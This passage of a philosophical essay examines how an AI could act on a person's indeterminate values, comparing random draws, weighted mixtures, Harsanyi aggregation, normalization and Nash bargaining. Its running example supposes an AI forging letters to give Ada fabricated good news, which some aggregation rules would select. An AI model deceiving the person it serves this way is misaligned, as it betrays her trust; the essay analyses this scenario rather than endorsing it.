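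Williams therefore proposes that Alpha keep a scoreboard, which starts with all the sharpenings. Whenever he acts, he strikes out those on which the act was impermissible, and at his next choice he randomizes among the rest. If he invests, he strikes out every sharpening on which he isn't Omega, so he will refuse the refund.

This gives the same overall chances as choosing a sharpening at the start. For example, suppose the AI must first decide whether to forge letters for Ada and, if it declines, must then choose between the school and the mood treatment. Two of the three interpretations oppose forgery, so it has a two-thirds chance of declining. If it declines, it rules out the signs interpretation and chooses B or C with equal chances, so each has an overall chance of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

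Williams finds some support for the scoreboard in how people classify colours. Imagine 99 borderline patches between red and orange, with 100 equally good places to draw the line. Someone judges them in order, starting at the red end. Once she has called 90 patches red, only ten places for the line remain, and nine of them make the next patch red. She is therefore likely to call it red, although she would probably have called it "not red" if she had seen it first. This fits the pressure people feel to keep giving the same answer. But Williams concedes that people who switch to "not red" often go back and change their last few answers, which the model doesn't allow.

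The scoreboard also doesn't reflect how much is at stake in a choice. Suppose the AI's first task for Ada is to buy her daughter a birthday present. A dictionary is slightly better on the flourishing interpretation, and a box of chocolates is slightly better on the other two. If the AI buys the dictionary, only the flourishing interpretation remains, so the girl will go to the demanding school.

Someone could also deny that the buyback needs fixing. Sarah Moss has defended the view that what it is rational to do now depends only on one's present state of mind. On a view like this, Alpha needn't be making a mistake when he takes the refund, even though he would have been better off rejecting the original deal. That may be reasonable for a man who has changed his mind about his own money, but it would hardly console Ada if she had lost the school fees that way.

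### Elga's objection

Adam Elga found a different problem with the scoreboard. Suppose the broker offers Alpha an extra 1 point to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting leaves all his options open, so he should obviously accept. But Alpha knows that he will choose at random after the wait, so waiting has the same expected scores as the coin toss, 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't. Investing now scores better on one sharpening and rejecting now scores better on the other, so the scoreboard rule forbids him to wait.

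If we judge whole sequences, however, the best one if he is Omega is to wait and then invest, which yields 101. If he isn't, the best one is to wait and then reject, which yields −89. Both sequences start with waiting, which the scoreboard rule forbids, even though the rule was supposed to help ordinary people carry out a good sequence.

Williams considers several replies. Alpha could decide now what he will do after the wait. This works here, but not if the later choice depends on something he would never think to plan for, such as a vote in a special session of the United Nations. We could instead ask which complete plan each sharpening recommends, and say that Alpha may take a step if it belongs to one of the remaining plans. All the plans begin with waiting. But this rule no longer explains his choice by his beliefs and desires about the options in front of him, which is how we normally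 explain what people do.

A third reply keeps the ordinary calculation but assumes, when scoring the options on each sharpening, that Alpha will later choose whatever is best on that sharpening. Waiting then scores 101 on one sharpening and −89 on the other, and is the best option on both. Williams admits that the assumption looks ad hoc, since Alpha knows that he is equally likely to do the opposite.

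The most ambitious reply, *mind-making*, tries to justify that assumption. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Alpha ought to believe that he is Omega, and so indeterminate what it would be rational for him to do. He expects to act rationally, which means investing after the wait on the sharpening where he is Omega and rejecting on the other. Suppose he waits and then invests. Since he takes himself to be rational, he can rule out the sharpenings on which investing was irrational, so he now really believes that he is Omega, even though the question had no answer.

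The scoreboard then records a change in what Alpha believes, whereas in the replies based on complete plans it only helps him act consistently. A coin toss wouldn't change his mind this way. If he invested only because a coin landed heads, his choice wouldn't favour either sharpening, so he would have no reason to rule one out and could still be tempted by the refund. Williams is attracted to mind-making but doesn't want the rest of the theory to depend on it.

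An AI can avoid some of these difficulties by adopting one of Ada's extracted utility functions. Williams credits Michael Caie with observing that one way to keep track of a complete plan is to adopt the beliefs and utilities that would justify it, and the AI does roughly that. The function ranks all possible worlds, including those with strange votes at the United Nations, so the AI can work out what to do when the time comes. If it keeps the same function, it won't pay for the school and then cancel, and it will wait whenever waiting has no disadvantage. This is a strong argument for drawing an interpretation once and keeping it.

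### The case against compromise

Williams's theory forbids hedging between sharpenings. Suppose a hospital patient is on the border between life and death. The doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre cheap one, or none, and money spent on a dead patient can't help anyone else. Williams gives no numbers, but these would fit the case:

| Treatment | Patient is alive | Patient is dead |
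|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 100 | −60 |
| Cheap | 70 | −10 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the patient were either alive or dead and the doctors thought each equally likely, the cheap treatment would have the highest expected score, 30 against 20 for the expensive one. But if it is indeterminate whether he is alive, the cheap treatment isn't best on any sharpening, because the expensive treatment is best if he is alive and no treatment is best if he is dead. Under Caprice, the doctors may not give the cheap treatment and have to choose arbitrarily between the other two options.

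E is in the same position as the cheap treatment. If one of Ada's interpretations were correct, and each were equally likely to be the correct one, E would have the highest expected score, 63.3, compared with 60 for B or C. If there is no fact about which is correct, Caprice forbids E. So what the AI does for her daughter depends on whether the tie comes from ignorance or from indeterminacy. The designers may be unable to tell, because a tie that seems to reflect indeterminacy could be due to a constraint they forgot. If they remember it next year and it leaves only one interpretation, an AI that drew at random will have had a two-in-three chance of acting on the wrong one, whereas E would have scored at least 60 whichever interpretation was left.

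The argument also assumes that a good option must be one that somebody with settled values would choose. That is plausible if the AI's task is to find out what Ada wants and then do it. But if there is no fact about which of three things she wants, an option that satisfies all three fairly well seems sensible, even though she wouldn't choose it on any one interpretation.

### A single draw for Ada

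Suppose the designers go ahead anyway and have the procedure pick one of the three interpretations of Ada at random, with equal chances, and keep it permanently. One advantage is that none of the three is determinately wrong about her. Another is that the AI's goal would match one of the interpretations, whereas a mixture would match none.

However, there is a one-in-three chance that the AI will forge the letters, and no chance that it will choose E. The draw's expected score on the flourishing interpretation is (100 + 20 + 0)/3 = 40, the same as for leaving things alone. On the contentment interpretation, it is about 43. E scores 65 on both. The draw does better than E only on the signs interpretation, by 70 to 60.

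Drawing again every year would spread the risk. Over ten years, the chance of forged letters every year falls from one in three to about one in 59,000, but the chance of at least one such year rises to about 98 percent. A year may be long enough to do lasting harm to the girl. If each year's score counts separately and switching itself does no harm, the expected total is the same as for a single draw. Caprice, applied to whole sequences, also forbids the yearly draws, because a sequence that switches between B, C and D isn't best on any interpretation.

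The timing of a single draw also matters. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that people should avoid judgement calls on indeterminate questions until they have to act. If the AI draws at the start, it settles what Ada wants before any decision depends on it. If the designers then discover the constraint that rules out the signs interpretation, an AI that had waited could drop that interpretation, but one that had already drawn it would still want to forge the letters. Switching to the school would be a loss of 50 points under the utility function it had adopted.

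### Choosing for someone else

In the original Cabinet case, Alpha decides what to do with his own money. The later paper considers choices in which other people may suffer for Alpha's benefit. Alpha will get a holiday, and in return he must choose either Omega or a third person, Beta, to do forced labour. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, he ought to choose Omega, because he would then do the labour for his own holiday. If he isn't, he ought to choose Beta, who would suffer less.

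Neither choice is determinately permissible. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (Rinard 2015) applies supervaluation to claims about what to do, which would leave it indeterminate whether Alpha may choose Omega. Williams calls anything that isn't determinately wrong weakly permissible, so either choice is weakly permissible for Alpha. An arbitrary choice can therefore be weakly permissible even when someone else may be worse off as a result.

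But Williams doesn't think that Alpha can be comfortable with his choice. When so much is at stake, tossing a coin seems callous. If you can save only one of two cats from a burning house, you may grieve for the other, but you can tell yourself that you did the best you could. Alpha can't, because another person in his position could choose the other way and would then judge that Alpha had acted wrongly. Alpha also has to admit that his way of making up his mind leads other people to the opposite conclusion, so it isn't a reliable way to find out what is right. An AI that made up its mind about what Ada wants would have to admit the same. If another AI drew a different interpretation from the same scan, each would conclude that the other was wrong about her.

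For this reason, Williams treats weak permission as a last resort. If Alpha could do the labour himself before entering the Cabinet, he should, because he would then certainly be earning his own holiday. As with the bower bird, this favours E if the AI only has to do better than leaving things alone, but not if it has to do what is best for Ada.

Alpha also differs from the AI in that he forms a belief of his own when he makes up his mind about whether he is Omega, whereas the AI's decision about what Ada wants leaves her wishes as indeterminate as before. Williams's defence was that a critic of an arbitrary choice would have to take a side on a question that has no answer. This defence works against a stranger, but less well against Ada. If she thinks about the mood treatment and decides that she wants above all for her daughter to flourish, she has settled the question for herself and can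 reasonably object to an AI that settled it differently on her behalf.

Williams is also wary of applying the argument from personal identity to every kind of indeterminacy, because different kinds may call for different responses. Williams thinks mind-making works well in law, for example. A judge may have to decide a dispute that existing law leaves open, and the ruling binds other people. But society has given judges the authority to do this, and the losing side can often appeal. Ada has given the AI no such authority, and if the draw is permanent, she can't appeal it.

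## Averaging over interpretations with weights

A random draw among Ada's interpretations never gives her daughter modest support (E), because E isn't best on any of them. A weighted average can choose it. The designers multiply each extracted utility function by a weight and add up the results to get a *mixture*:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The AI then takes *U* as its goal. Here are the results for Ada's five options in four versions of the calculation:

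| Option | Equal weights | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Signs scores times 10 | Signs split into four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave things as they are | 40 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| B: demanding education | 60 | **69** | 210 | 55 |
| C: mood treatment | 60 | 52 | 240 | 60 |
| D: fabricated good news | 33.3 | 20 | **333.3** | **66.7** |
| E: modest support | **63.3** | 64 | 243.3 | 61.7 |

In the second version, flourishing gets the most weight, then contentment, then signs. The third goes back to equal weights but multiplies every signs score by 10, which changes no preference on that interpretation. The fourth replaces the signs interpretation with four variants, and each counts as much as any other interpretation. The variants differ in how recent a sign has to be, but not in the scores they give the five options. The forged letters win in the third and fourth versions, although nothing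 about Ada has changed.

E's lead is fragile even without such tricks. If the weight on signs stays at one-third, E wins only when the weight on flourishing is between about 0.29 and 0.38. C wins below that range, and B wins above it.

### What the weights could mean

When no interpretation is the correct one, the weights can't be probabilities of being correct, so they have to mean something else.

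The weights could be degrees of truth, which Williams measures by the share of sharpenings on which a claim holds. Williams gives the example of a word, "hails", that could equally well mean heads or tails. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the probability that it will land hails is one-half on either meaning. Once everyone has seen it land heads, there is nothing left to find out, but "it landed hails" is true on only one of the two sharpenings, so it is true to degree one-half. Similarly, if the three interpretations of Ada have equal shares, it is true to degree one-third that she wants above all to receive good signs.

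To get an average from this, we must also assume that something she wants to degree one-third is worth one-third as much as something she fully wants. This assumption is fairly natural for survival. If Alpha half survives as Omega, then perhaps Omega's riches are worth half as much to him as his own would be, and with Williams's numbers he should invest whenever those riches are worth more than 20. It is less natural for Ada, who fully wants letters on one interpretation and has no wish for them on the other two.

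The weights could instead depend on how simple each interpretation is, or how well it fits the brain. One version halves an interpretation's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. Theories of prediction use such weights as prior probabilities that a hypothesis is true, so using them to combine values would need a new justification. The weights also fall very quickly as descriptions get longer. In our imagined example, the revenge interpretation of Ivan was 40 bits shorter than the protection interpretation in one programming language and 40 bits longer in another. The first language would give revenge about a trillion times the weight of protection, and the second would do the reverse. With either language, the average would depend almost entirely on one interpretation.

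For Ada, a difference of three bits could be enough. If the signs interpretation is three bits shorter than each of the others, it gets a weight of 0.8 and they get 0.1 each. The forged letters then score 80 and E scores 61. The signs interpretation might well have the shortest description, because Ku's procedure starts with contents about a person's own sensations and adds richer ones only when they explain more.

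Weights based on fit reuse a criterion that was already used to compare the interpretations. If two interpretations tie exactly on fit and simplicity, they get equal weights. If they tie because nobody knows how much simplicity to trade for a given amount of coherence, nobody knows how to set the weights either.

Even when all the interpretations are equally good, giving them equal weights requires a choice about how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose the flourishing interpretations differ in how far ahead Ada looks, from one year to a hundred. If every year in that range gets the same weight, about 91 percent of the weight goes to interpretations on which she looks more than ten years ahead. If every doubling of the period gets the same weight, so that one to two years counts as much as two to four, only half the weight goes to those interpretations.

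Work on AI ethics suggests a fourth source of weights. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) considers AI systems that have to combine several moral theories, and weights each theory by the share of people who endorse it. The designers could likewise ask a hundred people who know Ada what she wants most, and weight the interpretations by their answers. This would make sense if there were a fact about what she wants most, but without one the weights would describe her acquaintances' opinions rather than her values.

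I don't think any of these answers shows that one set of weights is correct for Ada. Choosing weights seems more like setting a policy on how much a loss on one interpretation should count against a gain on another. The designers can have good reasons for their policy, but they shouldn't present it as something they found in her brain.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities in this way doesn't depend on what the weights mean. It is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which he proved for a society made up of individuals. As stated by Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, it has three premises:

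- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Roughly, these require someone to rank all lotteries consistently, and they guarantee that we can describe her as maximizing expected utility.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- Society respects agreement, a condition called strong Pareto. It is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and it prefers one of them if at least one person does and nobody prefers the other.

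It follows that there are positive numbers α₁ to α*ₙ* and a constant β such that, for every lottery *p*,

*U*(*p*) = α₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + α*ₙU*ₙ(*p*) + β.

To apply this to a single person, we put interpretations in place of individuals and the AI's goal in place of society's preferences. An example with two interpretations shows why the result has to be a sum. Option X scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, Y scores 0 and 10, and Z scores 5 on both. A fair coin toss between X and Y has the same expected score as Z on each interpretation, 5, so the AI has to be indifferent between the toss and Z. If the AI maximizes expected utility, it values the toss halfway between X and Y, so it has to value Z halfway between them too. Any weighted sum meets this condition, but a rule that rates each option by its lowest score doesn't, because it gives X and Y 0 each and Z 5.

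The first premise holds for interpretations by design if each extracted utility function covers lotteries, as Ku agreed it should. The functions also need to rank the same lotteries. Pivato makes this explicit in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* by starting from one set of alternatives and all the lotteries over it. Ada's interpretations meet this condition if the designers keep every distinction that matters under any of them.

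The interpretations should also use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato stress that the theorem doesn't extend well to Leonard Savage's framework, where people form their own probabilities instead of facing lotteries with known chances. Economists treat that framework as standard, so this is a serious limitation for a theory of society. It matters less for Ada, because the AI can apply its own forecasts to all three interpretations.

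Respecting agreement, which seems the safest of the premises, requires an AI to prefer what is determinately better, whether that is an outcome or a lottery. A coin toss between B and C is determinately better than leaving things alone, even though neither B nor C is. A designer who wants to be able to defend whatever actually happens to Ada's daughter could accept the premise for outcomes and reject it for lotteries, and the theorem would no longer apply.

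According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, an exposition of Harsanyi's work, his original condition was weaker and required only that society be indifferent when everyone is. This allows negative weights. An AI that added Ada's flourishing and contentment scores and subtracted her signs score would satisfy the condition, and would make an effort to keep good news from her. Strong Pareto rules out negative weights, but it also requires a positive weight for every admissible interpretation, including one that is admissible only because the designers forgot a constraint.

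I find the second premise hardest to accept because it requires the AI to have a complete ranking. If there is no fact about whether Ada would prefer B or C, it isn't obvious why the AI's goal should rank them. The AI has to choose between them, but it could do so without ranking every possible lottery. The strongest reason for a complete ranking is practical, since an AI that maximizes one fixed mixture will never pay for the school and then cancel at a loss, as Alpha might with his investment. However, an AI that adopts one interpretation and keeps it has the same advantage.

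Even with all the premises in place, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that the theorem concerns a single profile, meaning one particular list of utility functions, so the weights may differ for another person with a different list. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If we multiply the signs scores by 10 and divide their weight by 10, the sum is unchanged, so "a weight of 0.2" means nothing until we fix the units.

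Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection to Harsanyi's own use of the theorem. *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves 2016) describes their view that even if Harsanyi showed that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, this doesn't justify utilitarianism. Those utilities represent how someone would choose between lotteries, and Ada's choices between lotteries don't show how to compare points on one interpretation with points on another.

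### Putting the scores on one scale

People who are unsure which moral theory is right have the same problem. They may want to choose the option with the highest expected value across the theories, but each theory has its own units. For example, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing and average utilitarianism by the average. If we match their scales in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will dominate almost every decision in a world with billions, but if we match them in an imaginary world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will dominate instead.

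MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a scale that gives theories "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. They note the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. The same is true of interpretations. Nobody is wronged if the contentment interpretation of Ada rarely affects the outcome, unless that harms Ada or her daughter. A better reason for equal say is that it prevents the choice of units from deciding the outcome. They come closest to our problem when they allow that a common scale could be useful even if there is no real fact about how two theories compare, and speculate that it could help with goods whose values are incommensurable.

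One method gives every interpretation the same range, from its worst option to its best. Ada's options run from 0 to 100 on the flourishing and contentment interpretations, but only from 40 to 100 on the signs interpretation. If we stretch the signs scores to run from 0 to 100 too, the equally weighted average is 54.4 for E, 51.1 for C and 48.9 for B. Multiplying the original signs scores by 10 now doesn't change these averages, because the stretching cancels it.

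However, options that nobody would choose can affect the range. Suppose we add a brutal boot camp, which scores 50 for flourishing, −400 for contentment and 40 for signs. The contentment range is now five times as wide, so the method shrinks all differences in contentment to a fifth of their previous size. The average then favours B, the demanding school, over E, because the school's effect on the girl's contentment now counts for less.

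MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject narrow methods, which set the scale separately for each decision. They prove that all such methods can lead someone to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. When there are only two options, equalizing the range gives one vote to every interpretation that has a preference, and majority votes can also cycle in this way. A broad method sets the scale once, using all the decisions that someone might face. This suits an extracted utility function, which covers all possible worlds anyway, but it requires a measure of how much each possible option should count. For this, they use the decision-maker's prior credences, the ones she would have before any evidence. Ada's own priors may differ between interpretations, so the designers would probably have to use the AI's.

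Even a broad range can give one theory too much influence. In one of their examples, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at the top or the bottom of its scale. If the two theories' scales are given equal ranges, her 1 percent confidence in the absolutist theory is therefore enough to forbid the lie.

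They tentatively recommend giving every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread around their average. This scales down a theory that puts nearly all its options at two extremes, because its variance is large for its range. Suppose one theory scores half the options 0 and half 1, while another scores 98 percent of them 0.5 and splits the rest evenly between 0 and 1. Both have the same range, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 for the first and only 0.07 for the second. Equalizing the variances would therefore make the second theory's scale about seven times as long as the first's. They also give two formal accounts of equal say, and equalizing variance is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions on both. In Ada's case, this method still favours E among the five options.

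But variance has a weakness too, since it depends on how we list the options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on joint work with the same three philosophers, shows that adding an exact copy of an option leaves the range unchanged but can change the variance. In Ada's case, suppose there are three identical schools, so we list B three times. The extra copies increase the variance of the flourishing scores from 1,220 to about 1,489 and reduce that of the contentment scores from 1,136 to about 870. After we equalize the variances, differences in contentment count for more than before. The mood treatment then narrowly beats E, so adding identical schools leads the AI to medicate the girl.

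In a similar example from the essay, two worlds differ only in a detail that doesn't matter on any theory, such as the colour of a distant star. Counting them as two worlds instead of one can change the scale under equal variance but not under equal range. The essay's author had expected little of the range method but found that it had all the formal properties the essay compares. However, it does badly in Sophie's case, so a designer has to decide which kind of failure would be worse.

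Another approach is to pick one comparison and give it the same size on every interpretation. A commenter on the essay suggests using the value of a dollar. For Ada, we could use the move from A to E, since it is an improvement on all three interpretations. It is worth 25 points for flourishing, 25 for contentment and 20 for signs, so we would multiply the signs scores by 1.25, and E would win. But if Ada hardly heard about the tutoring, E might score only 42 for signs. The move would then be worth only 2 points for signs, so we would multiply those scores by 12.5, and the AI would forge the letters. The less an interpretation's scores change with the chosen move, the more influence this method gives it.

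The designers should apply whichever method they use only once. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several approaches to moral uncertainty, including equal variance, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person has any credence in. A mixture with fixed weights and a fixed scale can't prescribe such a series, because a series that is worse on every interpretation has a lower weighted sum.

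### Counting interpretations

Even with a common scale, the forged letters still win when we split the signs interpretation into four. The simplest fix is to merge interpretations that lead to the same utility function. We need to do this anyway, because Putnam's permutations give vast numbers of interpretations that all rank worlds the same way.

But interpretations that differ even slightly are not merged, so if the four signs variants disagree about some remote world, they still count as four functions. The designers could then group interpretations into families and give each family a fixed weight. If the family of each of Ada's original interpretations gets one-third, each signs variant gets one-twelfth, and E again has the highest average, 63.3.

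This only works if we know what the families are. We could group flourishing with contentment because both are about the daughter, while signs are about Ada's evidence. If each family gets half the weight, split equally among its members, E wins with 62.5. We could also group contentment with signs because both concern how the girl's life seems to someone, whether to her or to her mother. Flourishing then gets one-half and the other two get one-quarter each, so B wins with 70, ahead of E with 63.75. Both groupings are sensible, and I can't see anything in Ada's brain that would favour one of them.

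A measure of similarity could replace the families. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if interpretations *i* and *j* are the same for our purposes, 0 if they have nothing in common, and something in between otherwise. Each interpretation then gets a weight proportional to

1 / Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum includes the interpretation itself. If the four signs variants are completely similar to one another and completely different from the rest, each gets one-twelfth, as before. If they are only half similar, signs gets about 44 percent of the weight in total, and E still wins with 62.8.

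It is difficult to decide which situations the comparison should cover. Ada's three interpretations nearly always agree about situations in ordinary life, so they would count as almost the same interpretation if the comparison covered only those. But they disagree about the worlds that a powerful AI could create. The designers would therefore have to decide how much those worlds count before they could tell how many different interpretations they had.

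### Weights that vary, and weights with a range

So far, each interpretation has had one weight for all options. Szabo and Modgil want the weights to depend on the situation and even on the option. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient from a burning hospital. The country is under blockade, so the insulin may save many lives, but the robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last. They therefore reduce the weight of a theory wherever its verdict depends on such unreliable predictions.

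Using different weights for different options can overrule a preference that all the theories share. In one example, two theories both favour the left-hand room over the right-hand one. The first scores the rooms 1 and 0, and the second scores them 4 and 3. The theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which stay the same for the left-hand room because both theories depend on the same shaky prediction there. For the right-hand room, the second theory relies on a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises to about 0.87. The weighted averages are 2.2 for the left-hand room and 2.61 for the right-hand one, so the robot chooses the right-hand room and saves the patient.

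Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. Perhaps it isn't for a robot that can't trust its own calculations, but we are taking Ada's scores as given. Suppose the demanding school adds a free afternoon that is worth one point on every interpretation. The new version would score 61 with equal weights, and the old version would score 69 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the AI judged them this way, it would turn down the free afternoon, although Ada would want it on all three interpretations. If the AI isn't sure what an option will lead to, it should account for that in the option's expected scores rather than change the weights.

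A range of weights is more promising. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord assume precise credences for simplicity, but say that their approach would also work with imprecise ones. Suppose the designers can't defend exact weights for Ada's interpretations, but are willing to say that each should be between 0.2 and 0.5. The AI then treats one option as better than another only if the first has the higher average for all weights in that range.

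On this rule, B, C and E all beat both A and D. The forged letters do best with half the weight on signs, but even then they score 50, while B scores at least 54 and C and E score more. The designers have therefore ruled out forgery without choosing exact weights, which they couldn't do by relying on agreement among the three interpretations. The rule doesn't rank B, C and E, since each has the highest average for some weights in the range.

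The limits of 0.2 and 0.5 are somewhat arbitrary too, and the result still depends on the common scale, though not on the exact limits. The forged letters beat E only if signs gets more than about 62 percent of the weight, so a designer who would never give it that much can rule them out without choosing a more precise weight. The designers could also average all the weights in the range, but they would then need weights for the weights, and would have to explain what those meant.

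### Treating a missing fact as an unknown one

The main objection to averaging is that it treats indeterminacy as if it were ignorance. An AI that thought each interpretation of Ada had a one-in-three chance of being correct would rank the five options the same way the equal mixture does. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an example from physics of why the difference matters. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it that we couldn't discover, while Einstein thought there was no such fact. They disagreed about the world itself, even though they expected the same measurements.

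The two ways of seeing Ada also differ in how much the AI would give up to learn which interpretation is correct. If one is correct, finding out which would let the AI choose an option that scored 100 instead of settling for an expected 63.3, so it would give up as much as 36.7 points for the answer. An AI that simply maximizes the mixture would give up nothing, because it sees nothing to find out. That is right if there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. But if the tie is really due to a forgotten constraint, the AI will pass up information worth 36.7 points.

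A second part of the objection is that the average chooses E, which Ada wouldn't choose on any interpretation. For Williams, who rejects compromise between sharpenings, this is enough to forbid choosing E. The usual defence of a hedge is that it does well on average when we don't know what is true, but that defence doesn't apply when there is no fact about which interpretation is right.

The reply is that E scores at least 60 on every interpretation, while every other option scores 40 or less on at least one. The designers also don't need to know whether the tie comes from indeterminacy or ignorance, because with equal weights and equal probabilities the average gives the same answer in both cases.

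I agree with this as a defence of E, but it is a weaker defence of averaging. Suppose E scored 59 on all three interpretations. It would still be a tolerable compromise on every interpretation, but B and C would beat it by 60 to 59, although B scores only 30 for contentment and C only 20 for flourishing. Averaging lets a large gain on one interpretation offset a large loss on another, and E won in the original table only because its average happened to be the highest. A designer who likes E because it is tolerable on every interpretation needs a rule that selects such options directly, and some bargaining rules do this without a common scale.

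## Treating interpretations as parties to a bargain

On an equally weighted average, the demanding school (B) beat a compromise that scored 59 on every interpretation, even though B is worse for contentment than having the AI do nothing. A bargaining rule would exclude B, because it treats the interpretations as parties who must all agree and rejects any option that leaves one of them worse off than no deal.

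### The product of the gains

The standard rule is the one John Nash proposed in 1950, which we used for Ada and Ben. Among the options that leave nobody below the disagreement point *d*, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one with the largest product of gains:

(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*d*)) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*d*)) × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *u*ₙ(*d*))

If there is no deal, suppose the AI leaves Ada's family alone (A), which scores 40 on each interpretation. Compared with that, B would lose 10 on contentment, the mood treatment (C) would lose 20 on flourishing, and the forged letters (D) would lose 40 on both. That leaves modest support (E), which gains 25, 25 and 20, with a product of 12,500. A coin toss between B and C is also acceptable, with expected gains of 20, 25 and 15, but their product is only 7,500.

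For a given total, the product of the parties' gains is larger when the gains are more even. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) compares a deal that gives two parties 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. Both deals add up to 8, but the products are 16 and 12.

Changing the scale of one utility function doesn't change which option wins. If we multiply all the scores on one interpretation by *k* and add a constant, the constant disappears when we subtract the score at *d*, and every option's product becomes *k* times as large. If we multiply the signs scores by 10, E's product is 125,000 and the coin toss's is 75,000, so E still wins. In an equal average, the same change made the forged letters win. So the designers don't need a common scale or any of the methods for constructing one.

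Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Scale invariance: rescaling a party's utility function doesn't change the solution.
- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that wasn't the solution doesn't change the solution.

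We can follow the proof with Ada's numbers. Scale invariance lets us divide the gains on the three interpretations by 25, 25 and 20, so that E gains exactly 1 on each, for a total of 3. The totals for the other options are 2.6 for C, 2.5 for B, 0 for A and −0.2 for D. A lottery's total is an average of these, so it can't exceed 3 either. In a larger problem where every combination of gains that adds up to 3 or less is available, the parties are interchangeable, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality each gains 1. If we then remove every combination that Ada's real options can't provide, E is still available, so by the fourth condition it is still the solution. No lottery beats E, because three non-negative numbers that add up to at most 3 can't have a product above 1.

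Dividing by 25, 25 and 20 has the same effect as giving the original scores weights of about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. E has the highest average with those weights, so a mixture could have reached the same result. But the designers would have had to choose the mixture's weights, whereas here the options and the disagreement point determine them.

### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have used bargaining to decide what one person should do when she is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) suggested a "Parliamentary Model", which he called a kind of metaphor. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the person does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest letting the delegates negotiate before they vote, then giving each option a chance of winning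 equal to its share of the votes. Since even a small group of delegates might win, the large groups have a reason to look for an option everyone can accept.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30 percent to one that counts the welfare of all vertebrates, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to one that forbids eating pork. The curry is permissible only on the last two views, which together have 30 of the 100 delegates. Newberry and Ord still expect the parliament to choose it, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

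Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use Nash's formula, with each theory's gain raised to the power of the person's credence in it. In logarithms, their rule maximizes

Σ *p*ᵢ log(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*d*)),

where *p*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i*. Logarithms make a rise in a theory's gain from 10 to 20 count as much as a rise from 20 to 40, so the rule favours theories that have gained little so far.

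Kaczmarek and colleagues show how bargaining can prevent waste. In their example, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which she should create more happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If each theory controlled half of her savings, one half would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. On both theories, buying bed nets against malaria is also good, though less good than the option that theory ranks first. The Nash solution is to spend all the savings on nets.

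Ada's interpretations have no credences that we could use as exponents. We can leave the exponents out, as the calculation for E did, but that gives every interpretation equal bargaining power, and the designers would have to justify that choice.

### If the parties can't agree

Nobody really negotiates inside Kira's head, so there is no fact about what would happen if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the task is simply to select a disagreement point that makes the rule work well. They suggest several, and Ada's result depends on which we use:

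| Disagreement point | Starting scores (flourishing, contentment, signs) | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves things as they are | 40, 40, 40 | E for certain |
| Lowest score on each interpretation | 0, 0, 40 | E for certain |
| The same, but ignoring A | 0, 0, 50 | E with probability 5/6, D with probability 1/6 |
| Random choice among the three favourites | 40, 43.3, 70 | About 69% E, just under 29% D, the rest C |

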